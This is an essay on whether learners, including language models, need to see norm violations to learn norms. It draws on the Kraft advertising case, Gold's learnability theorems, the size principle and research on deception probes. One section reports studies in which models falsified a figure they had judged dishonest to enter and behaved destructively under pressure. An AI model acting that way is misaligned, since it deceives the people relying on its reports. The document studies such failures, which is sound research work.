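# Why learning a norm may require seeing its violations

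## What it means to learn a norm from examples

A norm is a standard for which acts are permitted and which are forbidden, such as "do not harm" or "do not deceive". People learn norms partly from examples, and so do language models, the AI systems that learn to write by predicting large amounts of text. These examples can show permitted acts or forbidden ones. Whether a learner has to see forbidden acts is a question for learning theory and psychology. It has also become a practical question for AI developers, who decide which documents to train a model on and which to remove.

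Suppose a developer trains a model only on honest text: accurate news, truthful letters, and product descriptions that leave readers with correct beliefs. Someone then asks the model whether an advertisement for cheese slices is deceptive. In the advertisement, schoolchildren pose for a class photograph while an announcer warns that half of American school kids get too little calcium. The announcer adds that the brand "is made from five ounces of milk per slice", so the slices are concentrated with calcium.

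Kraft really ran this advertisement in the United States in the 1980s, and each slice did take five ounces of milk to make. But about 30% of the milk's calcium was lost in processing, so a slice had less calcium than five ounces of milk. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices advertising, found that the campaign implied the amounts were equal and ordered Kraft to stop. A federal appeals court, the Seventh Circuit, enforced the order in *Kraft, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1992). Kraft had already changed the wording of a companion advertisement from "has" five ounces per slice to "is made from" five ounces, and later added small print saying that a slice had 70% of the milk's calcium. The judge who first heard the case thought that neither change dispelled the false impression.

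The sentence about milk could appear in an honest product description. To reach the right verdict, a model has to work out what viewers will come to believe, compare that with the facts about the cheese, and recognize the mismatch as deception. It is unclear whether honest text could teach it to do all of this.

### Violations, permitted examples and near misses

A violation is an act, or a description of an act, that the norm forbids, and a permitted example is one that the norm allows. The cheese advertisement violates "do not deceive". The FTC's policy statement on deception (1983) discusses a similar case that is permitted. A few people may believe that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark, but an American baker who sells it under that name deceives nobody in the agency's sense, because the test is what a reasonable consumer would conclude.

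The same example can comply with one norm and violate a closely related one. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the traditional definition of lying as making a statement to another person that one believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. In one of the entry's examples, Mary's boyfriend asks whether she has seen her ex, Valentino, this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she also went on a date with him the night before. Because her statement is true and she is trying to deceive her boyfriend, it is a permitted example under "do not lie", on the traditional definition, and a violation of "do not deceive". Philosophers call a truthful but misleading statement like this a palter, and *Machine Bullshit* (2025) checks the output of language models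 for paltering and other kinds of misleading text.

Many rule-writers choose the wider norm. The European Union's directive on *Unfair Commercial Practices* counts a practice as misleading if it is likely to deceive the average consumer and sway a purchase, "even if the information is factually correct". *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how Anthropic's model Claude should behave, rules out creating false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis. It also allows Claude to say false things in a role-play or persuasive essay that a user has asked for, since both sides know that these are not sincere claims. A learner that has only learned to sort true statements from false ones has therefore not yet learned the norm, because true statements can violate it and false ones can be allowed.

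A near miss locates a boundary more precisely than most examples because it differs from a case on the other side in only one relevant respect. The Kraft case nearly provides one. Besides the claim about milk, the FTC examined a narrower claim that Kraft slices contained more calcium than imitation slices, although most imitations contained about the same amount. It found this claim in the advertisement that compared the two products but not in the schoolchildren's advertisement, which had much the same copy about milk and calcium without the comparison.

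### Why "negative example" is ambiguous

In machine learning, a positive example belongs to the category being learned, and a negative example does not. A lie is a positive example of deception and a negative example of honest speech. The term "negative example" is therefore ambiguous unless the category is named, and it is more confusing because "negative" can also mean "bad" in everyday use.

*Telling FIBS* (2026) describes detectors for which the falsehoods are the positive examples. Its detectors are probes, simple classifiers that read the internal activations of another model. Each training transcript $i$ has a label $y_i$, which is $+1$ for a falsehood and $-1$ otherwise, and the probe gives the transcript a score $s_i$. Training minimises the average of

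$$\log\left(1 + e^{-y_i s_i}\right),$$

which is small when label and score have the same sign and large when they disagree. Now reverse every label and flip the sign of every score. The product $y_i s_i$ stays the same, and so does the loss. As long as the data contain both kinds of transcript, it makes no difference which kind the researcher calls positive.

The choice of category matters a great deal when one kind of example is missing. "Learning from positive examples alone" means reading only lies if the category is deception, but reading no lies if it is honest speech. The terms "violation" and "permitted example" avoid this ambiguity because the norm determines which examples each term covers.

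### Four things a learner can achieve

A learner that has learned a norm may be able to tell violations from permitted acts, which is called recognition. It may also have a low propensity to violate the norm, meaning that it does not readily do so. It may apply the norm to new kinds of case, and it may be able to explain why a violation is wrong. People can have some of these traits without the others. A con artist, for example, recognises fraud very well and commits it anyway. Experiments find that the same is true of language models.

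Recognizing the right action is different from having the propensity to take it. In *Principled Under Pressure*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) gave a model each of 248 scenarios in two separate calls, once asking it as an observer which option was right and once placing it in the situation to choose. In one scenario, Dana works in a hospital office and has to enter the average emergency-room wait, which was thirty-eight minutes. An average below thirty would earn a bonus that pays for three jobs, including Dana's. As an observer, the small open model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct consistently judged that Dana should enter the true figure, but when placed in Dana's role, it entered twenty-nine minutes in 20 of 32 runs. Across the scenarios that passed the study's screening, the model about one time in five took the action it had judged wrong.

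The observer could reason before answering, while the agent had to reply with a single letter. When the agent reasoned about the stakes first, its choices moved back towards its judgment. The single-letter format may therefore account for some of the gap, but not all of it, because the gap shrank when the same format came without the bonus or other pressure. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) separates judgment from conduct more simply, by asking a model both "Is it right to report?" and "Do you report?" about the same situation. The second question still only shows what a model predicts or professes about itself. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that, in tests that let models act, some that had scored well on moral judgment behaved destructively when their goals conflicted or when they came under social pressure.

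A model that recognises familiar violations may also fail to recognise new ones. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), researchers trained probes to detect harmful requests. One probe, which read the activations of a small Google model, was right 99.6% of the time on requests like those in its training data, but only 29.5% and 34.2% of the time on two other collections of harmful requests. The researchers suspect that such probes pick up surface patterns in the wording.

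Deception raises the same difficulty because it takes so many forms. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) uses a list of sixteen, including white lies, evasion, forgery and partial truth. It measures how often a probe scores a deceptive answer higher than an honest one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On one set of lies told under pressure, a general-purpose deception probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing. A probe whose training instructions described dishonesty under pressure scored 0.697. The researchers chose that probe after seeing how all the probes did on the same data, so 0.697 is a ceiling on what targeting can achieve there, but this choice does not affect the general probe's score.

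Explanation is harder to score, because people themselves disagree about reasons. Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026), in *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, gave people and models 500 moral questions. Three leading models matched the majority human verdict on 88 to 89% of them. When respondents judged an act wrong, they also chose their reasons from ten principles, such as harm, truthfulness and promise-keeping. The overlap between two respondents is the number of principles both chose divided by the number either chose. It averaged 0.42 between two people and 0.35 between a person and a model. The models' reasons differ from people's, but most of that disagreement also exists among people. A learner can also state a principle but misapply it. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier work that found gaps between the abstract principles models endorse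 and their verdicts on concrete cases.

People may need examples of violations to recognize a breach of a norm or explain what is wrong with it, but not to follow the norm themselves. A shopkeeper who always states the price and condition of the goods in full does not deceive customers, and may manage this without ever having heard of bait and switch, in which a seller advertises a bargain without intending to sell it. An inspector, however, has to spot the trick in other people's shops, and a prosecutor has to explain to a court what was wrong with it.

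### Three ways of meeting a violation

Television viewers saw Kraft's advertisement as a bare violation, with no sign that anything was wrong. Readers of the Seventh Circuit's ruling see the same script as a marked violation, because the ruling quotes it at length and explains what false impression the FTC found in it and why. A mark can be as short as a label, a tag, a rebuke or a refusal.

A learner may instead be given only a general rule. The FTC summarizes deception as a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead a consumer acting reasonably, to the consumer's detriment. Someone who has read only that summary knows something about deception without having seen a case of it.

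The distinction reveals an ambiguity in the story of the model that has read only honest text. "Honest text" might mean text whose writers never try to mislead anyone. The court's ruling and an accurate history of a fraud are both honest in that sense, so a model trained only on such text could still encounter thousands of marked violations. Or the phrase might mean text in which deception never appears, even as something reported and condemned. That would exclude most crime reporting and a good deal of fiction. The two models would have learned from very different text, so their answers about the cheese might differ.

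### Where in training a violation can appear

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes how developers build a language model in stages. They first collect and clean a vast body of text. This step includes filtering, which means removing chosen documents or words, for instance because they are harmful or duplicated, or contain dangerous knowledge. Pretraining follows. In this first and largest stage of training, the model learns to predict the text and so acquires broad knowledge of language and the world. Pretraining takes weeks or months and produces a base model.

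Post-training then shapes how the base model answers and acts. Developers may train it further on chosen examples or use reinforcement learning, which rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. If the model gives a misleading answer and receives a penalty, its training now includes a violation that the model itself produced and the penalty marked as bad. Removing every lie from the pretraining data would therefore not by itself keep violations out of a model's training.

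Post-training can also change a model's conduct. Reblitz-Richardson compared two models that different organisations had post-trained from the same pretrained Llama-3.1 weights. Meta's version showed the gap between judgment and action, but the test detected none in Tulu 3, from the research institute Ai2.

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to a category, such as "harmful" or "harmless". Developers use classifiers to choose which documents to filter and to screen what goes into and comes out of a finished system. A probe is a classifier that takes a model's internal activations as input, and researchers train it to find out what those activations represent. For example, Natarajan and colleagues gave a model the same statement of fact under two instructions, one to play an honest person and the other a deceptive one, and trained a probe to tell from the activations which instruction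 the model had received. The main limit of the method, as Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers*, is that a successful probe shows that information is present in a model but not whether the model uses it. A probe that finds deception in the activations is therefore some evidence that the model recognizes deception, but very little evidence about its propensity to deceive.

### The question and the four positions

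To answer whether a learner needs to see violations, we have to specify what the violations are supposed to help it achieve, what form they take, and at which stage of training it sees them. We also have to specify how strong a need we mean, since a learner that could manage without violations might still learn faster or more reliably with them.

One position is that learners need to see violations, because permitted examples alone do not determine where a norm's limits lie. A second is that permitted examples are enough for a learner with suitable prior expectations. A third is that developers should filter violations out of the pretraining data, and a fourth is that they should keep violations in the data and mark them as wrong. Some of these positions are compatible. A developer could think that a model needs to see violations to recognise deception and still filter them from pretraining,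 as long as the model sees them later, marked as wrong.

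## The case that violations are needed to fix a norm's limits

Someone who reads thousands of honest product descriptions could wrongly conclude that a seller may say anything that is literally true. Every honest description fits that rule, so reading more of them will not correct the mistake. The court's ruling against Kraft would correct it at once, because the advertisement in that case broke the law with a true sentence about milk.

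The strongest argument that learners need violations generalises this case. A learner who thinks a norm permits too little will eventually see a permitted act that it had taken to be forbidden, and can correct its mistake. But if it thinks the norm permits too much, seeing permitted acts won't reveal the error, because it already expects all of them to be permitted. Children learning to speak face the same problem. In *Unsupervised Language Acquisition*, de Marcken (1996) observed that a learner who guesses too large a language "will never receive correcting evidence". Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives the example of a child who accepts all the sentences of English and also "Kicked Mary the boy". Everything the child hears from adults is consistent with this larger language.

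One remedy, which linguists call the subset principle, works for some norms but not all. The learner starts with the narrowest idea that fits and widens it only when a permitted act requires it. This works for the product descriptions because a learner could start with the stricter rule, that a description must leave readers with correct beliefs, and would never have a reason to give it up. But for some sets of possible norms, no strategy works.

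### Gold's model of learning

The proof comes from Gold's *Language Identification in the Limit* (1967), a study of when a learner can work out a language from examples of its sentences. Gold treats a language as a set of strings. The same model applies to norms if we treat a norm as the set of acts it permits.

The learner starts with a family of possible norms, one of which is correct. At each step it receives one piece of information and guesses a norm. Gold compared two sources of information. A "text" presents only permitted acts, in any order and with any number of repeats, and eventually includes all of them. An "informant" presents every act and labels it as permitted or forbidden. The learner succeeds if, after some finite time, its guess is correct and never changes again. It does not have to know that it has reached this point.

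To state this formally, let $X$ be the set of all acts and let $\mathcal{N} = \{N_1, N_2, \dots\}$ be the family, where each $N_i \subseteq X$ contains the acts that one norm permits. A text for $N$ is an infinite sequence $w_1, w_2, \dots$ whose members are exactly the elements of $N$. A learner is a function $M$ that takes a finite sequence of acts and returns a norm in $\mathcal{N}$. It identifies $N$ in the limit if, for every text for $N$, there is a step $t^*$ such that

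$$M(w_1, \dots, w_t) = N \quad \text{for all } t \ge t^*.$$

The family is identifiable from text if a single learner identifies every norm in it.

A single norm is always learnable in this sense, because a learner that always guesses it is right from the start. The difficulty depends on which other norms are in the family and how they overlap. Gold found that a learner with an informant can identify any language in the very wide class of context-sensitive languages. With a text, no learner can identify every regular language, even though these are simple enough for a machine with a fixed amount of memory to recognise.

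### A worked example: gift limits

Suppose a new clerk in a city planning office wants to know which gifts staff may accept from the public. Let act $k$ be accepting a gift worth $k$ dollars. The norm $P_n$ permits gifts of up to $n$ dollars, and $P_{\text{all}}$ permits any gift:

$$P_n = \{1, 2, \dots, n\}, \qquad P_{\text{all}} = \{1, 2, 3, \dots\}.$$

The clerk watches colleagues accept permitted gifts and never sees anyone get into trouble. No method of guessing can identify every norm in this family from such examples.

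To prove it, suppose that some learner $M$ could. We show $M$ act 1 again and again. If this continued forever, the sequence would be a text for $P_1$, so $M$ must eventually guess $P_1$. As soon as it does, we switch to act 2 and repeat that. If this continued forever, the whole sequence would be a text for $P_2$, so $M$ must eventually guess $P_2$. We then switch to act 3, and so on. The resulting infinite sequence contains every act, so it is a text for $P_{\text{all}}$. But $M$ keeps changing its guess, from $P_1$ to $P_2$ to $P_3$ and onward, so it fails to identify $P_{\text{all}}$, which contradicts the assumption.

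Without $P_{\text{all}}$ in the family, the clerk could always guess that the limit is the largest gift anyone has accepted so far, and for any $P_n$ this guess would eventually be right. If there is no limit, however, a clerk who guesses this way will always believe in one. The clerk might instead decide at some point that there is no limit, but if there is one, no gift that colleagues properly accept will reveal the mistake.

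Suppose the clerk sees a supervisor reprimand someone for accepting a gift worth 500 dollars. This violation rules out $P_{\text{all}}$ and every limit of 500 dollars or more, which leaves 499 norms. A clerk who now always guesses that the limit is the largest permitted gift seen so far is certain to settle on the right one eventually. With an informant, then, the clerk can identify any norm in the family by guessing $P_{\text{all}}$ until the first reprimand and the largest permitted gift after that.

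The violation can make the norm learnable even when it is far from the limit, as it is here, but a closer one makes learning faster. If the clerk sees one colleague properly accept 20 dollars and another reprimanded for accepting 21, this near miss fixes the limit immediately.

### When permitted examples are enough

Dana Angluin, a computer scientist, worked out in 1980 exactly which families a learner can identify from permitted examples. Each norm must have a "tell-tale", which is a finite set of its permitted acts that no narrower norm in the family also permits in full. After seeing the tell-tale, a learner can guess the norm without any risk that a narrower one is true. Formally, each $N_i$ must have a finite set $T_i \subseteq N_i$ such that no $N_j$ in the family satisfies

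$$T_i \subseteq N_j \subsetneq N_i.$$

Each gift limit $P_n$ has the tell-tale $\{n\}$, because any norm in the family that permits a gift of $n$ dollars also permits all smaller ones. $P_{\text{all}}$ has no tell-tale, because for any finite set of gifts whose largest is worth $m$ dollars, $P_m$ permits all of them and is narrower than $P_{\text{all}}$.

Lange, Zeugmann and Zilles (2007), in *Learning Indexed Families of Recursive Languages from Positive Data*, explain why tell-tales are necessary. If a learner identifies a norm $N$, some finite run of permitted acts must lead it to guess $N$, after which no further acts that $N$ permits will change its mind. Otherwise someone could keep changing the learner's mind forever, as in the proof about gifts. The acts in this run form a tell-tale. If a narrower norm in the family permitted them all, a text for that norm could begin with the same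 run, and the learner would guess $N$ and never correct itself.

Tell-tales are also sufficient. The learner can go through a numbered list of the norms and guess the first one that permits everything seen so far and whose tell-tale has already appeared. If the learner is a computer program, it also needs a procedure for listing the members of each tell-tale.

A program may guess too broadly because it has listed only part of a norm's tell-tale. When it finds the rest, it may have to withdraw the guess, even though the guess still fits every example it has seen. Lange and Zeugmann proved that, for some learnable families, no program can avoid guessing too broadly. So the subset principle is not a complete solution, even where permitted examples are enough.

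### Detecting violations is as hard as identifying the norm

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, applied this theory to hallucinations, the fluent but false statements that language models sometimes produce. In their setup, $K$ is the set of true statements and $G$ is the set of statements a language model produces. A detector knows a family of sets that includes $K$, but not which set is $K$. It receives true statements one at a time and can check whether the model would produce any given statement. It must eventually settle on the right answer to whether $G \subseteq K$, meaning that everything the model produces is true.

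Karbasi and colleagues proved that a detector can do this for exactly the families identifiable from true statements alone. One direction is straightforward, because a learner that can identify $K$ can then check the model's statements against $K$ one by one.

For the other direction, suppose that a detector works. A learner can give it a candidate set for $K$ in place of the language model's output, and the detector eventually settles whether that candidate contains anything false. The stream of true statements rules out any candidate that leaves out a truth. If the learner always guesses the first candidate on its list that passes both tests, it eventually identifies $K$. A working detector would therefore show whether a guess is too broad, which true statements alone cannot do. For a family without tell-tales, such as the gift limits, no detector can do this.

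Labelled errors make the problem solvable for every countable collection, meaning one whose members can be put in a numbered list. The detector now receives every statement in some order, each labelled true or false, and checks whether the language model produces each false one. If the model produces any falsehoods, one will eventually appear in the stream.

This second result is weaker than it may seem. The labelled stream eventually contains every false statement, so the detector only has to look errors up, whereas a practical detector is mainly needed to judge statements that nobody has labelled. Karbasi and colleagues leave open how many labelled errors a detector needs and what happens when some labels are wrong. They also describe labelled errors as "fundamentally necessary" for detection, but their theorem shows this only for families without tell-tales. Their own illustration, the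 family containing the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on, has tell-tales. A learner can identify the correct set by guessing the multiples of the greatest common divisor of the examples so far.

To apply the theorem to norms, let $K$ be the permitted acts and $G$ the conduct of some person or AI model. An inspector who sees only permitted acts can then determine whether this conduct ever violates the norm only if those acts are enough to show the norm's limits. A shopkeeper who only has to keep finding permitted things to do, rather than recognize violations, has an easier task, and in the same framework permitted examples are enough for it.

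Each act in the sets must also include its context, such as the audience, the surrounding claims and the facts about the product, because Kraft's line about milk is honest in some settings and misleading in others. The sets can represent this, since, as Johnson points out, each element can include as much context as we like. They can't represent borderline cases, because every act is either in the set or outside it. Karbasi and colleagues think such cases make detection even harder. But where people disagree about a norm's exact boundary, it is also less reasonable to expect a learner to find it exactly.

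### How far the theorems reach

In the proof about gifts, someone watches the learner's guesses and chooses the next example to mislead it. Real colleagues do not arrange their gifts this way. Johnson argues that this greatly limits what Gold's theorem implies about children. Gold's learner must succeed on every possible ordering of the examples, while a child has to succeed only on normal speech and can end up with a language that is merely close to its parents'. But the child must learn within a few years, whereas Gold's learner may take any finite amount of time.

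The clerk could learn from normal examples by treating the absence of larger gifts as evidence of a limit. After seeing 1,000 gifts, all worth 20 dollars or less, the clerk might conclude that there is a limit. Gold's theorem still applies to this clerk, because a text for $P_{\text{all}}$ could include no larger gifts until after the first 1,000. But the policy might work very well in an ordinary office. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, which has never caused problems for people who make calculators. On this view, the theorem doesn't show that children need to hear which sentences are wrong, or that people or AI models need to see violations to learn a norm from ordinary examples.

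Karbasi and colleagues report that their results also hold when examples arrive at random, rather than in an order chosen to mislead the learner. The learner may still not know how common each permitted act is. If only one in a million gifts offered by the public is worth more than 20 dollars, an office with no limit will look just like one with a 20-dollar limit for years. Never seeing an act is therefore good evidence that it is forbidden only if the learner has some idea of how often permitted acts occur. With suitable assumptions about those frequencies, a learner can use the size principle, under which each new example makes the narrower hypotheses that still fit more probable.

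The theorems also concern what happens eventually, and the difference they find between learning from permitted examples and learning from violations can disappear when there is a deadline. Suppose the limit is either 20 or 50 dollars and the clerk must know which after 1,000 examples. Johnson uses a case like this to show that a learner with a deadline can fail even with only two hypotheses, since the first 1,000 gifts might all be worth less than 20 dollars. Labelled violations would not necessarily help, because the examples could instead be 1,000 reprimands for gifts of 100 dollars or more, which both norms forbid. The clerk needs to see a gift that one norm allows and the other forbids, such as a 30-dollar gift, with a sign of whether it was allowed. Shafer (2021), in *Language Identification in the Limit*, uses the limitations of Gold's definition to motivate a later one, probably approximately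 correct learning, under which a learner only has to be likely to get close to the truth after a limited number of examples.

Another reason not to apply the impossibility result directly to an AI model is that a neural network can represent only finitely many rules, since it has a fixed number of weights, each stored with finite precision. Every finite family of rules has tell-tales. To build one for a norm, collect one act for each narrower rival that the norm permits and the rival does not. In principle, then, permitted examples could always identify the right rule among those a given network can represent. But there are astronomically many of these rules, and ordinary training does not search through them from the narrowest to the broadest. A network can still learn a rule that is too broad, and every permitted example will fit that rule.

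### The violations in the theorems are labelled

Gold's informant labels every act, and so does the stream of statements in the second theorem of Karbasi and colleagues. These results therefore support showing a learner labeled violations, but they don't support showing it unlabeled ones.

A bare violation can mislead a learner in the same setting. Suppose the limit is 20 dollars and the clerk sees a colleague openly pocket a 35-dollar gift, and nobody reacts. If the clerk assumes that everything staff do openly is permitted, the limit will seem to be at least 35 dollars, and seeing gifts accepted within the real limit will not lower that estimate. de Marcken makes a similar point about language, that errors in what a child hears make the problem of overly broad guesses worse. Karbasi and colleagues assume that the stream of true statements contains no errors, so their impossibility result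 does not depend on bad data. Pretraining data do contain bare violations, such as fraudulent advertisements copied without comment.

The marks matter because they give the learner information about what the norm forbids, but stated rules can provide this too. An office notice forbidding gifts above 20 dollars gives a clerk the exact limit without any examples. The theorems apply to learners that have only examples, whereas a language model also reads laws, codes of conduct and policy statements. Stated rules work less well for deception than for gifts, because learners often need cases to see how the FTC's reasonable-consumer test applies.

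The theorems also don't specify when a learner should see a violation. A reprimand that the clerk sees after three years refutes $P_{\text{all}}$ just as well as one seen on the first day. Karbasi and colleagues connect their result to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a form of post-training that relies on people's judgments of a model's answers. The formal argument is therefore compatible with filtering violations out of pretraining.

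### Knowing what to refuse

An informal version of the argument does bear on pretraining. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) discusses the concern that filtering could be a problem because a model might need to know about undesired things to respond to them properly, for example by refusing. It cites Wu (2021) for the point.

Suppose someone asks a model to write a letter offering investors 3% a month, and mentions that later investors' deposits will fund the payments to earlier ones. This is a Ponzi scheme. A model that has never read about such schemes might mistake the request for ordinary fundraising and write a persuasive letter.

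Gold's learner understands every norm in the family from the start and lacks only the evidence to choose between them. Unlike the clerk, the model in this example may lack the concept it would need to see what is wrong, so a single marked violation in post-training might teach it very little. It might learn to avoid promises of 3% a month but still help with a scheme that pays investors in the same way while promising them a share of a gold mine's profits. Broad knowledge of fraud, which a model would normally acquire in pretraining, could make the later marked examples much more useful.

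The strength of this argument depends on what the model has to learn. To refuse the request, it must recognise a fraud but need not be able to run one, so a developer might be able to remove detailed instructions and keep the general account of how such schemes cheat people. Some of this recognition may not require descriptions of fraud. A model that can do arithmetic and has learned that investors expect their returns to come from a business could infer that the payments will stop when new deposits run out, and that the letter hides this from its recipients.

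## The case that permitted examples and prior expectations are enough

A new visitor to a library who never sees anyone eating at the desks soon concludes that the library forbids it, even if there is no sign and the staff haven't told anyone off. Many people sit there for hours and some must get hungry, so if the library allowed food, someone would probably have brought some.

Gold's learner can't rely on this kind of reasoning, because someone may have arranged its examples to mislead it. Real learners usually can, and they also start with expectations about which norms are likely and only have to be probably right. Permitted examples may therefore be enough for them.

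### The size principle

Suppose the clerk in the planning office is considering two norms. The narrow one permits 10 kinds of gift, such as flowers and chocolates. The broad one permits those and 10 more, such as wine and concert tickets. The clerk sees colleagues accept 10 gifts, all of kinds that the narrow norm permits. Both norms fit what the clerk saw, but if the broad one were true, about half the gifts should have been things like wine and tickets.

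Bayes' rule turns this into a calculation. Let $h$ be a possible norm, $|h|$ the number of kinds of act it permits, and $X$ a set of $n$ examples. The prior $P(h)$ is how probable the learner thinks the norm is before seeing any examples. If each example is an independent random draw from the kinds that the norm permits, all equally likely, then each has probability $1/|h|$, and

$$P(h \mid X) \propto P(h)\left(\frac{1}{|h|}\right)^n$$

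for every norm that permits all the examples. Any other norm has probability zero. The odds between the clerk's two norms are therefore

$$\frac{P(\text{narrow} \mid X)}{P(\text{broad} \mid X)} = \frac{P(\text{narrow})}{P(\text{broad})} \times \left(\frac{20}{10}\right)^n.$$

After 10 examples, the odds have shifted towards the narrow norm by a factor of $2^{10}$, or 1,024. A clerk who began by thinking the broad norm 100 times as likely would favour the narrow one by about 10 to 1. This growing advantage for the narrower norm is called the size principle.

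The clerk can now recover from a guess that is too broad, which a learner in Gold's model could not always do from permitted examples alone. The clerk could still settle on the narrow norm by mistake, because if the broad norm is true, 10 gifts in a row will all be of the narrow kinds about once in 1,024 times. The clerk will correct that mistake on first seeing a colleague properly accept a bottle of wine, which the narrow norm forbids.

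A norm's prior probability matters as much as its size. Size alone would favour the narrowest norm, which permits only the kinds of gift the clerk has already seen. To generalise, the clerk has to start out thinking that such arbitrary norms are very unlikely.

The missing examples also have to be common enough under the broad norm that their absence would be noticeable. If a fraction $q$ of the gifts accepted under the broad norm would also fit the narrow one, each observed gift that fits both multiplies the odds in favour of the narrow norm by $1/q$. In the example above, $q$ is one half. In the office where only one gift in a million is worth more than 20 dollars, $q$ is 0.999999, and the clerk would have to see almost 700,000 smaller gifts just to double the odds that there is a 20-dollar limit. Similarly, the absence of an unusual sales trick from honest text is little evidence of a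 norm against it, because few sellers would think of it anyway.

### When silence is not evidence

The calculation assumes that the examples are drawn from the permitted acts, which psychologists call strong sampling. If the only shops near the planning office were a florist and a chocolate shop, the public would bring flowers and chocolates whatever the norm was. These gifts would be equally probable under both norms, so even 10,000 of them would leave the odds between the norms unchanged. This is weak sampling, in which something other than the norm determines which acts the learner sees, and those acts happen to be permitted.

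People partly account for this difference. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that people followed the size principle more often when the task made strong sampling explicit, but even then not consistently.

Text from the web does not fit the assumption. People write about a swindle because it is unusual, and they rarely record that a shop gave them the correct change, so a permitted act may be missing from the text only because it is dull.

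Web text also contains violations. If a learner that applies the formula strictly takes even one bare violation for a permitted example, the probability of the true norm falls to zero, and no later example can raise it. The learner can avoid this by assuming that a small share of the examples are violations. It then needs a way to tell a common violation from a rare permitted act, and frequency alone can't distinguish them, because a violation such as a white lie is probably more common in novels than a permitted act such as swearing an affidavit.

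A developer could make the assumption more accurate by removing violations from the text. But an act's absence would then be evidence of what the filter removes, which may differ from what the norm forbids.

### How children learn grammar with little correction

Children seem to learn a very complicated set of rules from permitted examples. According to *'Ideal learning' of natural language* (Chater and Vitányi, 2007), they receive little or no feedback that a sentence is ungrammatical, and seem unwilling to use the feedback they do get. Yet children learning English end up saying "I gave the library a book" and "I donated a book to the library", while avoiding sentences like "I donated the library a book".

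Many linguists have concluded that children must be born with some knowledge of grammar that rules out the mistakes nobody corrects. Others think general principles of learning are enough, and Hsu, Chater and Vitányi (2011) describe a continuing debate about how much each contributes. Both sides can accept that children learn from permitted examples with the help of prior expectations, but they disagree about how specific those expectations have to be.

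Chater (2004), in *What can be learned from positive data?*, argues that if the lack of correction made language impossible to learn, it would create the same problem for anything people learn from experience. Astronomers, for example, only see planets do what the laws of physics allow, yet they have worked out a great deal about what those laws rule out.

Chater and Vitányi make the case mathematically by describing an ideal learner. It looks for the shortest computer program that reproduces all the language it has heard, and uses that program to predict what comes next. They assume that the language is produced by a computational process that takes random coin flips as input. Ray Solomonoff had proved in 1978 that such a learner's total squared prediction error stays finite over an endless stream of data, so its errors must shrink towards zero. Chater and Vitányi use this result to show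 that the learner can, with high probability, learn to judge arbitrarily well which sentences are grammatical.

The preference for short descriptions works against rules that are too broad, for much the same reason as the size principle. In the clerk's example, recording which kind of gift someone accepted takes about 4.3 bits if there are 20 equally likely kinds, but only 3.3 bits if there are 10. The narrow norm therefore saves one bit per gift. If it takes 8 more bits to state than the broad norm, it gives the shorter overall description from the ninth gift. Adding an exception to a grammatical rule can also eventually shorten the overall description, as long as the excluded sentences remain absent. A later paper by Vitányi and Chater, *Identification of probabilities*, reports that a learner can learn exceptions from positive data.

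These results show that the information is there in principle but, as Chater and Vitányi acknowledge, not that children can extract it. The ideal learner has unlimited data and makes calculations that no computer can carry out. The result about grammatical judgements also assumes that the language contains no errors.

That last assumption is a bigger problem for moral norms than for grammar. The ideal learner counts a sentence as grammatical if it predicts that people might say it. This works because most of what adults say is grammatical, or close to it. But people often say dishonest things, so a perfect predictor of web text would predict fraudulent advertisements along with honest ones.

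### Staying within a norm without knowing its limits

A learner may not need to know where a norm's limits lie to respect them. In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) kept Gold's model almost unchanged, so an adversary chooses the examples and the learner gets no feedback, but they changed the learner's goal. The learner only has to produce a new act at each step, rather than identify the norm, and after some finite time every act it produces must be permitted. They proved that one method achieves this for every countable family of norms, provided that each norm permits infinitely many acts.

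The gift limits show how this is possible. If each gift on each day counts as a separate act, there are always new ones to choose from. Once the clerk has seen a colleague properly accept 20 dollars, accepting any gift worth up to 20 dollars is safe, because every norm that fits the example permits it. The clerk can stay within the norm forever without finding out whether there is a limit. Kleinberg and Mullainathan compare this to guessing a hidden convex shape from a few points inside it. The points don't determine the outline, but any point on a line between two of them must also be inside.

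In some families, the examples are the only acts that all the fitting norms permit, so no new act is certain to be safe. A learner that goes through a numbered list of norms and acts on the first one that fits can get stuck on a norm that is too broad. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method instead uses what they call critical norms. A norm is critical if it fits all the examples so far and permits only acts that every earlier fitting norm on the list also permits. At step $t$, the learner finds the last critical norm among the first $t$ and chooses a new act that this norm permits.

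To see why this works, let $N_z$ be the true norm. If an earlier norm on the list forbids an act that $N_z$ permits, that act eventually appears among the examples and eliminates the norm. Once all such norms are gone, every earlier norm that still fits is at least as broad as $N_z$, so $N_z$ is critical. Any critical norm further down the list must be at least as narrow as $N_z$. Once the learner reaches $N_z$ on the list, the last critical norm therefore permits nothing that $N_z$ forbids, and the learner is safe without having to know whether that norm is $N_z$.

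This is why permitted examples can be enough for the honest shopkeeper even where they are not enough for the inspector.

However, the theorem allows the learner to commit any finite number of violations before it settles down, and the learner can't know when it has done so. This may be tolerable for grammar but is much less so for "do not harm". Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove a stronger result for finite families, where a fixed number of distinct examples is always enough for the learner to produce permitted acts from then on. A clerk who knows that the limit is either 20 or 50 dollars doesn't even need an example, because accepting nothing above 20 dollars is safe either way.

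The shopkeeper also chooses what to do, whereas an AI assistant has to respond to whatever users ask. Kleinberg and Mullainathan extend their main result to a setting where someone else supplies a prompt and the learner must continue it.

### The cost in breadth

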